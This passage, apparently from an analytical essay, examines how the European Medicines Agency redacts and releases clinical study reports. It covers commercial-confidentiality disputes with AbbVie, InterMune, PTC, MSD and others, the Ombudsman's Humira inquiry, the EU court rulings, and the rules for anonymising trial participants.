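Adverse reactions do not appear among these categories.

The accepted redactions affected 134 of the 1,308,244 published pages, or about 0.01%. Later figures are less detailed. Quigley reports that EMA published documents from 46 COVID-19 procedures in 2022. Companies asked for commercial redactions in seven of them, and EMA accepted some in three. The overall rate was again 0.01%. As before, EMA usually rejected requests because the information was already public or the company had not justified its request sufficiently. Quigley told companies that EMA does not expect to see any confidential information in clinical documents.

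### What the low rate may hide

The 0.01% figure understates how often commercial redactions affect a particular medicine, because study reports contain thousands of pages of tables that no company would want to hide. EMA accepted at least one commercial redaction in 19 of 54 procedures (35%). The 0.01% figure also excludes personal-data redactions, which removed the patient case narratives in full in half of the procedures.

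Companies can also keep confidential information from being published by leaving it out of the study report. Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that Stephen Bamford, a senior official at the drug company Janssen, recommended this as the safest way to stop EMA from publishing it.

Writers of trial documents have received similar advice. Hamilton (2019), in *Regulatory Public Disclosure*, went through EMA's first-year figures for readers of the journal *Medical Writing* so that they could "carefully consider CCI presentations" (CCI is commercially confidential information) in their own documents. *Overcoming confidential information challenges faced by study sponsors today*, in the same journal, reports that many manufacturers are examining how to minimise references to confidential data as they write. That article is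 about applications to run trials, but the same teams may well write the study reports.

These sources show that companies have considered the tactic, but not how often they use it or what they leave out. In many cases it may do no harm, since a study report can describe a laboratory test in general terms while the exact conditions go into another part of the dossier, where EMA's assessors can still read them. It would be worse if companies stopped writing down the reasons for their decisions, such as why they dropped a dose or added an exploratory measurement, because neither the regulator nor the public would then see those reasons. EMA can require a company to answer questions, but it may not know that there is something to ask about.

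The low rate in the first year is probably not explained much by companies writing their reports with publication in mind. Many of the study reports in those packages must have been older than the policy, and EMA published its manual only in March 2016. Some companies may have been cautious earlier because EMA was already releasing reports on request, but most could not have known in detail which redactions EMA would refuse. The first-year figures are therefore fairly good evidence that clinical reports contain few commercial secrets that a company can defend.

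Companies asked for commercial redactions in 52% of the procedures published in the first year, but in only 15% of the COVID-19 procedures published in 2022. This difference is hard to interpret. Companies may have learned which requests EMA would reject, or removed sensitive details before submitting the reports. The COVID-19 procedures also included many changes to products that EMA had already assessed, such as boosters and vaccines for new variants, so companies may have had less left to redact.

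Companies could have dropped weak requests. Pink Sheet's *Removing Confidential Data In Clinical Trial Reports Is ‘Like Stepping On Lego’* cites a transparency expert's claim that more than 90% of the commercial redactions proposed under the EMA and Canadian rules concern public information. EMA's own first-year count is much lower, at 172 of 454 requests (38%). EMA may have missed some public sources, or the expert may have counted redactions that companies propose internally but drop before submitting the package.

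## Disputes that ended without a judgment

In early 2013, before Policy 0070 existed, two American companies, AbbVie and InterMune, became the first to sue EMA over trial reports. They wanted to stop it from releasing documents that people had requested under Regulation 1049/2001. EMA had already given requesters almost two million pages. Both companies settled, so the courts did not rule on whether trial reports are confidential until 2018 and 2020.

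### AbbVie and Humira

In November 2012 EMA received a request for three clinical study reports on Humira (adalimumab), AbbVie's drug for rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease and other inflammatory illnesses. Two of the reports had supported its approval for Crohn's disease, and the third had supported a change to the product information. The requester was a private citizen, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*.

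EMA decided on 14 January 2013 to release the reports, and AbbVie sued on 29 January. AbbVie also brought a second case over Humira documents that somebody else had requested. The European Medicines Agency (2015) later told the Ombudsman that AbbVie had not proposed redactions to particular passages because it claimed that the public had no right to any document from a company's dossier.

The EU General Court's *Order of the President of the Fourth Chamber of the General Court* (2013) lists five EU countries, the European Ombudsman and the consumers' organisation BEUC in support of EMA, and admits five industry associations in support of AbbVie. EMA had opposed admitting four of the associations, partly because some members of three of them had requested similar documents themselves. The court admitted them because the case raised a question of principle for the whole industry.

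On 25 April 2013 the President of the General Court, which hears such cases first, granted AbbVie interim relief, requiring EMA to withhold the reports until the court decided the case. The President reasoned that a judge handling an urgent application should not be the first to rule on public access to clinical study reports, or to weigh AbbVie's commercial interest against the public's interest in reading them.

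EMA appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whose Vice-President set the order aside on 28 November 2013. A company seeking interim relief must show that serious and irreparable damage is foreseeable with a sufficient degree of probability, and AbbVie had not proved the facts behind its claim. The Vice-President wanted proof for each document or piece of information that AbbVie considered confidential. He sent the application back to the President of the General Court to examine whether EMA could release part of the reports.

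AbbVie now proposed specific redactions for the first time. On 12 February 2014 the President of the General Court asked both sides whether they had reached an agreement. EMA says it took the question very seriously because so much time and money had already been spent on the case. EMA rejected some of AbbVie's redactions, accepted others and replaced its original decision with a narrower one. AbbVie dropped both cases. The requester received the redacted reports on 11 April 2014, about 17 months after asking for them.

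EMA described the redactions as "very limited" and said they did not significantly affect the readability of the reports, according to The Pharma Letter's *EMA confirms AbbVie's withdrawal of court cases*. Murray (2014) pointed out in *Abbvie withdraw case against European Medicines Agency* that the settlement prevented the court from interpreting "commercially confidential information" in this case.

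### InterMune and Esbriet

EMA decided on 15 January 2013 to release documents from the dossier for Esbriet (pirfenidone), a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. InterMune sued on 11 February. Its claim was narrower than AbbVie's because it challenged the release only of information that was not yet public.

Accounts of who requested the documents conflict. *Interim relief granted in challenge to EMA's decision* (2013), a summary of the court order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the requester a competitor, while the trade news site PMLive mentions academic researchers. The law firm's account is probably more reliable because it was written about the order itself.

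Esbriet was InterMune's only marketed product. According to Pharmafile's *InterMune drops EMA lawsuit over data release* (2014), the company argued that releasing confidential information about the drug would cause serious and irreparable economic harm, partly by jeopardising its intellectual property.

InterMune obtained and lost interim relief on the same days as AbbVie. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) reports that the Vice-President did not accept that an alleged violation of fundamental rights was enough to establish serious and irreparable damage. The President of the General Court still had to decide both applications again, and EMA said it would not release the documents yet, according to BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing* (2013).

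In June 2014 InterMune withdrew its application for interim relief. The main action was still pending on 17 July, according to the EU General Court's *Order of the President of the Fourth Chamber of the General Court* (2014), although Pharmafile reported that the whole case was over. Murray's *A surprising development in the case of InterMune vs the EMA* (2014) points out that InterMune still wanted to stop the release but no longer asked for the order that would prevent it before the judgment. That case was also settled out of court, according to Röttger-Wirtz's *The EMA Access to Documents Policy put to Trial* (2018).

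### Why interim relief favours secrecy

A company that wants interim relief has to satisfy three conditions, which the EU General Court's *Order of the President of the General Court of 20 July 2016* names in a later dispute over EMA documents:

- **A plausible case.** The company's arguments must be serious enough to deserve a full hearing.
- **Urgency.** Without the order, the company would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment.
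- **Balance of interests.** The company's interest in freezing the decision must outweigh the interest in carrying it out at once.

When a judge decides whether to freeze a release, the balance of interests favours secrecy because publication cannot be undone. If the judge refuses the freeze and the company later wins, the victory is worth little because competitors have already read the report. If the freeze is granted and EMA later wins, the requester still receives the same report, only later. Judges can therefore treat a freeze as the safer mistake, although the delay cannot be undone for a doctor who needed the data in the meantime.

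Unsettled law also makes it easier to show a plausible case. In 2016 the drug company PTC obtained interim relief against EMA, and Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that the President of the General Court cited "novel questions of principle". The questions were still novel partly because AbbVie and InterMune had settled. EMA argued that PTC's exclusive rights in the EU were enough protection, but the President replied that competitors could easily use the data elsewhere. He also counted a competitor's request for the study as a sign of its commercial value.

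The urgency condition can work against the company. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice had already insisted on it in September 2013, in a case about the glass manufacturer Pilkington, which wanted to keep details of a cartel decision confidential. He let Pilkington keep its interim protection but corrected the reasoning, holding that even a company that relies on fundamental rights must prove serious and irreparable harm, as Lexgo's *Serious and irreparable harm must be proven even in interim measures* (2013) explains. For trial reports, this means the company must say which passages would harm it, which gave AbbVie and EMA something to negotiate about.

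### The Ombudsman's Humira inquiry

Emily O'Reilly, Diamandouros's successor as European Ombudsman, found EMA's brief explanation of the redactions unconvincing and opened an inquiry on 16 April 2014, five days after EMA released the reports. Her staff compared the redacted and unredacted versions and read EMA's internal emails, and on 27 October she sent EMA 75 questions.

The European Ombudsman's *Letter to the European Medicines Agency* (2014) accepts the redactions that protected patients' personal data and those that hid the names of AbbVie's service providers and software. But the agency had also blacked out considerations behind the size of the trials, part of the reasons for choosing the doses, every change to the trial protocols and statistical plans, and some results and conclusions about how well Humira worked. One sentence reported that patients on the drug had "a (redacted) greater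 (redacted) change" in a score for intestinal damage. The Ombudsman thought that some of the remaining text could mislead readers.

EMA staff had doubted some of the redactions. In one email, a reviewer indicated that a sentence about sample size only reflected standard practice. The redaction was accepted anyway in a later email because it "does not harm the understanding of the CSR" (clinical study report). O'Reilly replied that this was irrelevant, since the law allows a redaction only if disclosure would harm a protected interest.

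In its answer of 30 January 2015, EMA admitted that it should not have redacted the text at issue in about a quarter of the questions, and blamed the volume of documents and the time pressure. It gave two different reasons for removing the protocol changes, neither of which concerned commercial harm. In April 2014 it had told the Ombudsman that readers might misinterpret the changes. In the 2015 answer it said that the requester had not specifically asked for the appendix containing the protocol.

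EMA defended most of the other redactions by pointing to AbbVie's "ongoing development" of Humira. AbbVie was studying a new dosing regimen, and information about it later became public. But EMA acknowledged that AbbVie had not shared the details of its plans, so EMA could hardly judge how a particular passage would help a competitor.

EMA had meanwhile released most of the disputed text to a researcher who had asked for the same reports. Some of the information had become public by then, which explains part of the difference. Still, EMA redacted much less when it reviewed the reports without a lawsuit pending. AbbVie did not object to releasing the passages EMA admitted redacting by mistake.

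Four sets of commercial redactions still concerned O'Reilly when she closed the inquiry in June 2016:

| Redacted material | EMA's reason | O'Reilly's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Two measurements in the procedure for handling blood samples | They belonged to AbbVie's detailed technical method | AbbVie seemed to have released very similar measurements |
| Response to Humira in subgroups of patients | AbbVie planned to adjust doses for different subgroups | The tables compared patients on the same dose, and some figures seemed to contradict the published text, which reported no clinically important differences |
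| Results of tissue examinations | They gave insight into a new dosing regimen that AbbVie was discussing with a regulator outside the EU | The tables compared points in time and not doses, and EMA had released other passages it had first redacted for this reason |
| Lot numbers | They could reveal where and when AbbVie made the product | Every box of medicine carries one, and researchers may need them to trace an effect to a particular batch |

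O'Reilly was not convinced that these redactions were justified, but she was "broadly satisfied" with EMA's progress and asked it to reconsider them if anyone requested the reports again. She also rejected EMA's argument that some of the hidden results were of minimal value to the requester. People do not have to give reasons for requesting a document, so an institution cannot refuse a request because it thinks the document would be of little use to them.

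The Ombudsman's main suggestion was a public disclosure schedule, in which a company requesting a redaction would state which event will end the secrecy, such as publication of the development plan in a journal. She believed that everything in a study report except patients' personal data should eventually become public. She cannot force EMA to follow her suggestions, and commercial redactions still have no expiry date. However, EMA did change its position on lot numbers in its manual for Policy 0070.

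### The missing requester

Neither settlement gave the person who requested the documents a say in the redactions. AbbVie's lawyers could argue for redacting each passage, and EMA had a duty to the public but also a reason to end a costly case. The requester could not argue about particular passages because only AbbVie and EMA had read them.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, a requester who receives a partial refusal can ask the institution to reconsider by filing a confirmatory application. EMA stressed that nobody had done so for the Humira reports, and that no requester had claimed an overriding public interest. It therefore dismissed such an interest as "speculative and theoretical".

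In its letter of 11 April 2014, EMA described the redactions only briefly, gave no detailed reasons and did not mention the missing protocol changes. O'Reilly accepted that EMA need not justify every redacted word, but said that its explanation must let readers check whether the exception applies.

The Ombudsman had joined the Humira case but not InterMune's, so O'Reilly learned of the Humira settlement when the court informed her that AbbVie had withdrawn.

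### The 2014 quarrel over Policy 0070

Readers were in a similarly weak position while EMA was drafting Policy 0070. The first draft, from June 2013, would have let anyone download trial reports that raised no concerns about personal data, according to BioWorld's *Critics hit out at EMA on data transparency U-turn*. In May 2014 EMA circulated a plan that let people read the reports only on screen, through EMA's own interface, and only if they accepted strict conditions of confidentiality and use. O'Reilly objected in a letter to EMA and then publicly, in the press release *Ombudsman concerned about change of policy at Medicines Agency* (2014). EMA denied that it was undermining access rights.

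The European Medicines Agency's *Redaction principles* (2014), a draft that formed part of the plan, lists places in the reports where companies might hide information. Most of its entries reappear in Annex 3 of the adopted policy. Under the draft, the company would prepare the redacted version. If the two disagreed, EMA would consult the company and then make the final decision. If companies later justified other kinds of redaction, EMA and the industry associations, but not researchers, would "discuss in good faith" whether to add them to the list.

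AllTrials, a campaign for the publication of all trial results, said the plan would make researchers' work almost impossible. A reader who cannot save or print anything would struggle to analyse thousands of pages of tables. In an open letter, the campaign also warned that the unclear guidelines would lead to "excessive redaction" and that researchers would have to accept a clause letting companies sue them directly for breaking the terms of use. The signatories expected this to discourage research, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA reverses plans to limit trial data access, concerns remain* (2014).

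EMA dropped its screen-only restriction in June 2014 and agreed to let people download, save and print reports for academic and other non-commercial research. GaBI Online's *EMA changes transparency plans to increase access to data* reports that O'Reilly welcomed this but remained "puzzled" that EMA had replaced its original draft with one closer to the industry's wishes. The final policy kept the permission to download, save and print, but users could still be sued, since companies can enforce the terms of use themselves.

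## The court cases on whether trial reports are confidential

In 2015 three more companies sued EMA to stop it from releasing documents about their medicines, and this time none of them settled. On 5 February 2018 the EU General Court ruled against all three: Pari Pharma, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health. PTC and MSD appealed to the Court of Justice, which dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020, against its legal adviser's recommendation. A company that wants to keep part of a trial report from a requester now has to tell EMA, before EMA decides, which passages would harm it if released, and how.

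### Article 4(2)

The exception for commercial interests, in Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001, also covers intellectual property and gives way to "an overriding public interest in disclosure". The regulation does not define commercial interests, so, as Röttger-Wirtz points out, EMA had to work out the scope of the exception itself, and critics accused it both of releasing too much and of hiding too much.

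Under the exception, EMA first decides whether disclosure would harm the company, and it weighs the public interest only if it would. PTC complained that EMA had never weighed the interests in its case. The General Court replied that EMA had no reason to, since it had found nothing confidential in the passages it wanted to release.

The cases also involved three neighbouring provisions. Article 4(3) protects decisions that an institution has not yet taken. Article 4(4) requires EMA to consult the company that supplied a document, unless it is already clear whether EMA will release it. Article 4(6) requires an institution that may withhold only parts of a document to release the rest.

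The courts interpret all these exceptions strictly, because they depart from the principle that the public should have the widest possible access. An institution that refuses access must show specific, actual and reasonably foreseeable harm. This test is older than the drug cases, which were mostly about whether it applied to trial reports.

### Requests from competitors

According to Röttger-Wirtz, a competitor had requested the documents in all three cases.

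Pari Pharma's case concerned Vantobra, which treats the same condition as Novartis's TOBI Podhaler. The Novartis product had orphan status, which EU law gives to medicines for rare diseases and which normally keeps similar medicines off the market for ten years. Vantobra could enter earlier only if it was clinically superior, and EMA's committee concluded that it was. Novartis challenged Vantobra's authorisation and asked for the committee's reports on similarity and superiority, so Novartis had a reason to read them other than to copy the product.

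MSD Animal Health and its sister company Intervet objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. EMA counts five reports, while Brennan's *EU Court of Justice Denies EMA Appeal to Release Documents* (2017) mentions three. The requester's name is not public. Mills & Reeve's *Three rulings confirm EU regulator's approach* refers only to an "undisclosed third party".

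PTC's case concerned a clinical study report and produced the fullest record. PTC had developed Translarna (ataluren) for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. In January 2014 EMA's committee recommended against authorising the drug because PTC had not shown that its benefits outweighed its risks. PTC asked for a re-examination, and in May the committee recommended a conditional authorisation, which the European Commission granted on 31 July 2014. Regulators use this type of authorisation when patients urgently need a medicine but the trial data are not yet complete, and the company has to renew it every year.

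On 29 July 2015 another pharmaceutical company asked EMA for the report on the main trial behind the authorisation, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber) of 5 February 2018* (2018). EMA told PTC about the request on 13 October. PTC replied that the whole report was confidential. When EMA disagreed, PTC repeated its claim and refused to mark particular passages as confidential.

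On 25 November EMA decided to release the report with redactions of its own. It removed:

- discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration about the trial's design
- batch numbers, materials and equipment
- exploratory tests
- the method for measuring the concentration of the drug
- treatment dates and other dates that could identify patients

PTC had thus received some protection without asking for it.

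PTC sued on 9 December 2015, and EUCOPE joined the case to support PTC. On 20 July 2016 the President of the General Court suspended the release until judgment. EMA appealed, but on 1 March 2017 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice upheld the suspension. He also upheld the suspension in MSD's case.

### The argument for a general presumption

A general presumption of confidentiality lets an institution refuse access to a whole class of documents without examining each one. The Court of Justice had already accepted such presumptions, for example for the European Commission's files on cartels. Under competition law, only the investigated companies and complainants can see parts of those files, and the court reasoned that general access under Regulation 1049/2001 would undermine those limits.

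PTC wanted the same protection for drug applications. The law on EU-wide authorisations, Regulation 726/2004, requires EMA to publish a public assessment report, a summary for health professionals and a patient leaflet for each medicine. PTC argued that legislators had thereby decided how much the public should see, and that everything else in the dossier was confidential. It also said that redacting reports line by line was too much work, and that companies would be less frank with regulators if they feared publication.

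The General Court rejected this argument mainly because drug law does not restrict access to files as competition law does. Regulation 726/2004 does not limit who may read an application file, and it expressly applies Regulation 1049/2001 to EMA's documents. The court treated the three published documents as a minimum. The presumptions that courts had accepted also concerned ongoing proceedings, whereas the Commission had authorised Translarna almost a year before the request. An institution also cannot refuse access because redaction takes time.

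PTC also relied on the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, which obliges governments to protect undisclosed test data against unfair commercial use. The court accepted that it had to read EU law in line with TRIPS, but found that the treaty does not give intellectual property absolute priority over disclosure. It also found that data exclusivity and the redaction of real secrets together provide enough protection.

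The court should have given more attention to the worry that publication would make companies less frank. A company must submit its trials to get an authorisation, so it has little choice about the main evidence. But it can explain less, and companies wary of publication have already considered doing so. A presumption of confidentiality would remove their reason for explaining less, but it would also keep readers from seeing the harmless pages, which are the large majority.

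### The value of the whole report

PTC's second argument was that the report was confidential as a compilation. EMA's public assessment report already contained some of the data, but PTC said that "the whole is more than the sum of its parts", because it had put the data, design and analysis together according to an inventive strategy. Pari similarly argued that the sensitive and public passages in its reports formed an "inseparable whole with economic value".

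The General Court did not rule out in principle that a combination of information could be confidential. It said that the company must show that the combination itself is commercially sensitive, and that PTC's claim was too vague to do so. In Pari's case, it indicated that merely compiling published studies is not enough, but that drawing new scientific conclusions from them or developing an inventive strategy might be.

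A combination of public facts can be valuable. A rival might find the dose in a journal and the entry criteria in a trial registry, and still learn something from the company's explanation of why it chose them. But a company that believes this can ask EMA to redact the explanation. PTC instead claimed that the entire report was confidential, including long tables of results that reveal little about strategy, and so did not identify any specific passages for the court to protect.

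### The roadmap argument and data exclusivity

PTC also said that the report would give competitors a "road map" for getting their own products authorised. MSD made a similar claim about its toxicology reports, which it said reflected regulatory knowledge and innovative study design.

The General Court found that neither company had shown anything new in its methods. PTC's trial followed official guidelines and used widely known methods of recruiting patients, measuring outcomes and analysing results. MSD had not offered scientific evidence that its reports contained anything unique. The court also gave no weight to the high cost of the studies, because every drug company has such costs.

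This reasoning has a gap, because guidelines leave companies many choices and a rival could benefit from seeing which ones worked. Following a guideline is good evidence that a method is not secret, but it does not prove that every decision in a report is common knowledge. The companies did not point to particular decisions, which could have filled the gap.

The court also relied on the data exclusivity covering PTC's trial data and the ten years of market exclusivity Translarna had as an orphan medicine, both of which continue after disclosure. A rival with the report would therefore still have to develop its own drug and run its own trials. The court added that it was hard to see how information could harm PTC almost ten years after the drug's launch.

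That last point is weaker, because a rival can use the report now to plan its trials and be ready when the ten-year exclusivity ends. It can also enter the market earlier if its similar product is clinically superior, as happened with Vantobra. PTC raised this exception, and the court replied that the rival would still need its own tests and results.

The remaining harm is that publication helps a competitor avoid mistakes and save time. The companies and EMA disagree most deeply here, because EMA counts this effect as a benefit. One stated aim of Policy 0070 is to let all developers "learn from past successes and failures". The legal protections are meant to stop rivals from submitting a company's data as their own, but they do not stop them from learning from it.

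### Use of the reports outside the EU

The companies' best argument was that a competitor could obtain a report from EMA and submit it in a country where EU data exclusivity does not apply and the regulator accepts other companies' data. EMA warns that release is not a licence to use the documents, but it cannot control how they are used abroad.

The General Court called this argument vague. PTC had not shown that the danger was real in any particular country, and the report lacked important details, such as the method for measuring the drug's concentration. The court also reasoned that if EMA withheld every study because some foreign regulator might accept it, the EU public would lose its right to documents about authorised medicines.

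The court's objection applies to blanket claims of secrecy. A company could overcome the objection by naming a country, citing the rule that lets applicants there rely on published data, and identifying the results that such an application would need. However, those results would often be the main findings on benefit and harm, which doctors and researchers need most. An overriding public interest might still justify releasing them, but the court did not have to decide that.

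### Advocate General Hogan's opinion

On 11 September 2019, Advocate General Gerard Hogan sided with the companies in his opinions on the PTC and MSD appeals. An advocate general gives the Court of Justice independent advice on a case, which the judges do not have to follow.

Hogan concluded that the General Court had made two legal errors, according to *Transparency vs. Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (Chatzidimitriadou, 2019), a summary by a Sidley Austin lawyer who welcomed the opinions. He thought that a general presumption of confidentiality did cover the reports, and that the General Court was wrong to find that releasing them would not harm the companies. He also reasoned that the commercial exception may apply where the law does not sufficiently protect valuable data against abuse outside Europe.

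He recommended that the Court of Justice set aside the Translarna judgment and send the case back, because the General Court needed to re-examine complex questions of fact. He did not say that the report had to stay secret, and he accepted that EMA may examine a report individually instead of relying on a presumption. LexBlog expected his approach to make it harder in practice for EMA to find, after such an examination, that data were not confidential.

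Drug companies and their lawyers saw the opinion as a possible turning point. Pinsent Masons' *'Flood' of disclosure of clinical study reports curbed for now* cites two of the firm's lawyers, who thought the opinion would end the automatic release of documents that contain know-how or describe expensive safety tests. *A busy week at the Court of Justice*, by Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, describes the opinion as a threat to years of work on trial transparency.

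Hogan's starting point is reasonable, since a detailed report on a successful trial will usually be of some use to a competitor. The trouble with a presumption is that the burden of showing that a document falls outside it rests on the requester, who, like the person who asked for the Humira reports, has not read the document.

### The Court of Justice's judgment

The Court of Justice did not follow Hogan. Its judgments of 22 January 2020 were its first on access to documents from a drug company's application, according to the Court's press release on the two cases, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020).

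The judges relied on a point Hogan had conceded, that an institution may apply a general presumption of confidentiality but may always examine a document individually instead. EMA had examined the reports and redacted some passages, so the companies could not complain that it had not presumed them confidential. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether study reports qualify for a presumption.

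The court was more sympathetic to the companies on commercial harm, at least in principle. According to Stockebrandt (2020), *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, the judges in PTC recognised that misuse of released data can harm a company, and that a competitor might use the data to win approval more easily outside the EU. They also said that the severity of the harm does not matter. In its own PTC judgment, the General Court had referred to information that could "seriously undermine" a company's interests, which is a stricter test.

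PTC still lost, because it had not given EMA enough information. A company has to identify the passages and explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, so a court can understand how disclosure would foreseeably cause harm. A general claim that somebody might misuse the report is not enough.

A company also has to give EMA its explanation before EMA decides. The courts judge the decision on the information EMA had at the time, so the witness statements that the companies produced later could not help them.

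### Criticism of the judgments

Stockebrandt, who works at the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, calls the result a disproportionate "duty of disclosure". He supports transparency but thinks companies now have to classify all their data in advance, because the dossiers are huge and EMA's deadlines are short. PTC, for instance, had 17 days between EMA's notice and its first reply, including an extension. He wants EU legislators to strike a new balance.

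The burden is real, but he probably overstates it for trial reports, because companies with a new medicine already do this work for Policy 0070 and can reuse it when someone requests the reports. His criticism is stronger for the manufacturing and animal-study sections, which Policy 0070 does not cover but which anyone can request. It was also stronger in 2020, when EMA had suspended publication for most medicines.

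Röttger-Wirtz, writing after the 2018 judgments, found it hard to say what would still count as confidential. The General Court had required proof of novelty and unique expertise without listing the kinds of information that qualify, so she expected disputes between EMA and the companies to continue. She also asked whether requests from competitors serve public health. The question is fair, since drug companies made about 47% of the requests EMA received in 2018, according to Stockebrandt. But EMA could not plausibly refuse a doctor a report it had released to a competitor. Röttger-Wirtz concludes that EU law favours openness regardless of the benefit of each request.

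*We Can Only Presume* (2021), a case note in a Cambridge University Press journal, criticises the Court of Justice for leaving the relationship between commercial interests and general presumptions of confidentiality "shrouded in mist". The General Court had denied the presumption partly because drug law contains no special rules restricting access. The note points out that the Court of Justice had declined to endorse such rules as a criterion in an earlier case brought by the environmental group ClientEarth. The Court of Justice avoided saying which criteria do apply by treating the presumption as optional.

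### Later cases

Amicus Therapeutics brought a similar case over Galafold, its drug for Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder. In 2016 another drug company asked EMA for several documents about the drug, including a clinical study report. Amicus first proposed only limited redactions of personal data. Two weeks later it claimed that the whole report was commercially confidential and asked EMA to wait for the PTC judgment. EMA refused, and Amicus sued in January 2017.

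The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)* (2018), delivered on 25 September, repeats much of the reasoning in PTC. Amicus also argued that disclosure would violate its fundamental rights to privacy and property. The court answered that these rights do not automatically exempt a company's business documents from disclosure, and that Amicus still had to say which information was confidential and how it would be useful to others. Amicus had not done so, despite several requests from EMA. Its position as a small or medium-sized company with a single product on the market made no difference.

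In April 2018 EMA told Intercept Pharma that a law firm had requested documents about its medicine Ocaliva. Intercept relied on a different exception, arguing that disclosure would undermine court proceedings, which Article 4(2) also protects. It lost in the General Court in 2019 and on appeal in 2020, as Plesner's *New judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2020) reports.

In a more recent case, the redactions stayed in place. In December 2021 a member of the public asked EMA for documents about Comirnaty, BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech had submitted them to meet a condition of the vaccine's authorisation that required more data on the active substance and the finished product. EMA released three documents with redactions and removed some of the redactions when the requester objected. The requester then sued for full disclosure.

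Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* explains why the requester lost. The judges read the unredacted documents and found that the hidden passages contained highly technical test results, based on BioNTech's know-how, that could save competitors money and work. The requester argued that public health and transparency outweighed this harm. The court replied that EMA had already released most of the relevant information, withholding only a limited amount of technical data, and that he had not shown how releasing that data would serve patients. His appeal, registered in 2026, was pending when Chambers described the case.

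The Comirnaty ruling is consistent with the earlier ones because it protected specific technical details after a judge had checked them. But it also shows how difficult the second step of Article 4(2) is for requesters, who have to explain why the public needs a passage they cannot read. The judges' inspection only partly solves this problem, because they can tell whether a passage is sensitive but not what an independent chemist might find in it.

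### What the courts left open

The judgments did little to clarify what counts as an overriding public interest. In Pari's case the General Court hinted that monitoring a medicine's side effects after launch might qualify. Emily O'Reilly went further when she closed her Humira inquiry. She thought EMA should always disclose information that helps clinicians understand a medicine's safety and efficacy, even if this harms the company. The courts have not adopted her view, and they have repeatedly held that general appeals to transparency are not enough.

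The Court of Justice also left open whether EMA could choose to apply a presumption of confidentiality to study reports. The General Court had said that no such presumption exists, but the Court of Justice said only that EMA did not have to apply one. EMA can therefore keep examining reports individually for as long as it wants to. If it began refusing whole reports, a requester would have to rely on the General Court's reasoning.

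The courts held that the decision to grant a conditional authorisation is separate from the later decision to grant a full one, so the first procedure is over once the conditional authorisation is granted. PTC also argued that the annual renewals kept its procedure open, but it raised this for the first time on appeal, so the Court of Justice could not consider it and that question also remains open.

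### The cost of delay

PTC lost in both courts but kept the report from the requester for almost four and a half years after the request. During that time, doctors could prescribe Translarna based on a trial whose full report EMA had decided in 2015 to release. The European Commission ended the drug's conditional authorisation on 28 March 2025 by declining to renew it, as EMA's committee had recommended, according to EMA's *Translarna* page.

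After it lost on interim relief in March 2017, EMA seems to have stopped contesting delays. In April it promised Amicus that it would withhold the Galafold report until 60 days after the court's final decision, and Amicus dropped its application for a suspension. The requester therefore waited more than two years. EMA also agreed to withhold the Ocaliva report until the court had ruled, and to stop examining a further batch of documents from the same request.

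These promises probably avoided a round of litigation that EMA was likely to lose. But they also let a company delay a release by a year or more by suing, even with an argument that the courts had already rejected. A lawsuit over publication under Policy 0070 holds back only the disputed passages, so readers lose less. RAPS's *EU court backs EMA in trio of transparency cases* reports that EMA maintained that the access cases did not affect that policy.

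## How trial participants are made unidentifiable

Companies also remove text to protect trial participants' privacy. In the first year of publication under Policy 0070, privacy redactions affected about twice as many applications as commercial ones. The privacy redactions also hid side effects, which companies are not allowed to withhold as trade secrets.

EU data protection law covers information about identifiable people but not anonymised data, so a company can publish a trial report once it has changed or removed enough detail to make participants unidentifiable. In its 2018 manual for Policy 0070, EMA requires that participants remain unidentifiable by any method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

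Trial reports rarely contain participants' names. Hospitals send the company each participant's data under a code number and keep the names. EMA calls this pseudonymisation and does not accept it as anonymisation, because a report may still give a participant's age, country, illnesses and treatment dates, and someone might identify the participant from the combination.

### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

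A direct identifier points to a person on its own. Names, email addresses, phone numbers, signatures and full addresses are direct identifiers, and companies black them out because they have no scientific use.

The participant's code number is an exception. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the woman who fainted in week two is the same woman who left the trial in week six. The company may therefore replace the number with a new one. But the new number also links every detail about her, which makes her easier to recognise, so EMA leaves the choice to be made case by case.

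Quasi-identifiers are background details that can identify someone when combined, such as sex, age, ethnicity, weight, country and the dates of medical events. Readers need many of them, because a drug may work differently in older or heavier people and medical practice differs between countries.

A detail counts as an identifier only if it differs between people, is stable enough to appear in other sources, and is something an outsider could know. A blood test result from one morning differs between people, but hardly anyone could know it. EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) notes that even the participants are unlikely to know such values.

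Dates and places carry the most risk because outsiders can find them most easily. The EMA tells companies to remove the link between a participant and a hospital, since one large hospital may have treated many of a country's participants. For the same reason, the lead investigators' names appear in the report only in the place for their signatures.

### The three criteria

EMA accepts two ways of showing that a report is anonymous. Both come from a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the group in which EU data protection authorities then worked together. The first is to show that readers cannot do any of the following:

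- **Singling out:** isolate the records of one individual.
- **Linking:** connect separate records about the same individual.
- **Inference:** deduce information about an individual.

If the report fails any of these criteria, the company has to assess the risk of somebody identifying a participant. EMA expects useful trial reports to fail, because readers have to follow participants from one visit to the next and draw conclusions about patients.

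The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, proposed a narrower version of the inference criterion in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Suppose a trial shows that a drug often makes older women dizzy. Anyone can infer that an older neighbour who takes it may feel dizzy, even if she was in the trial. The draft does not count this inference against the report, because the same conclusion would follow without her data.

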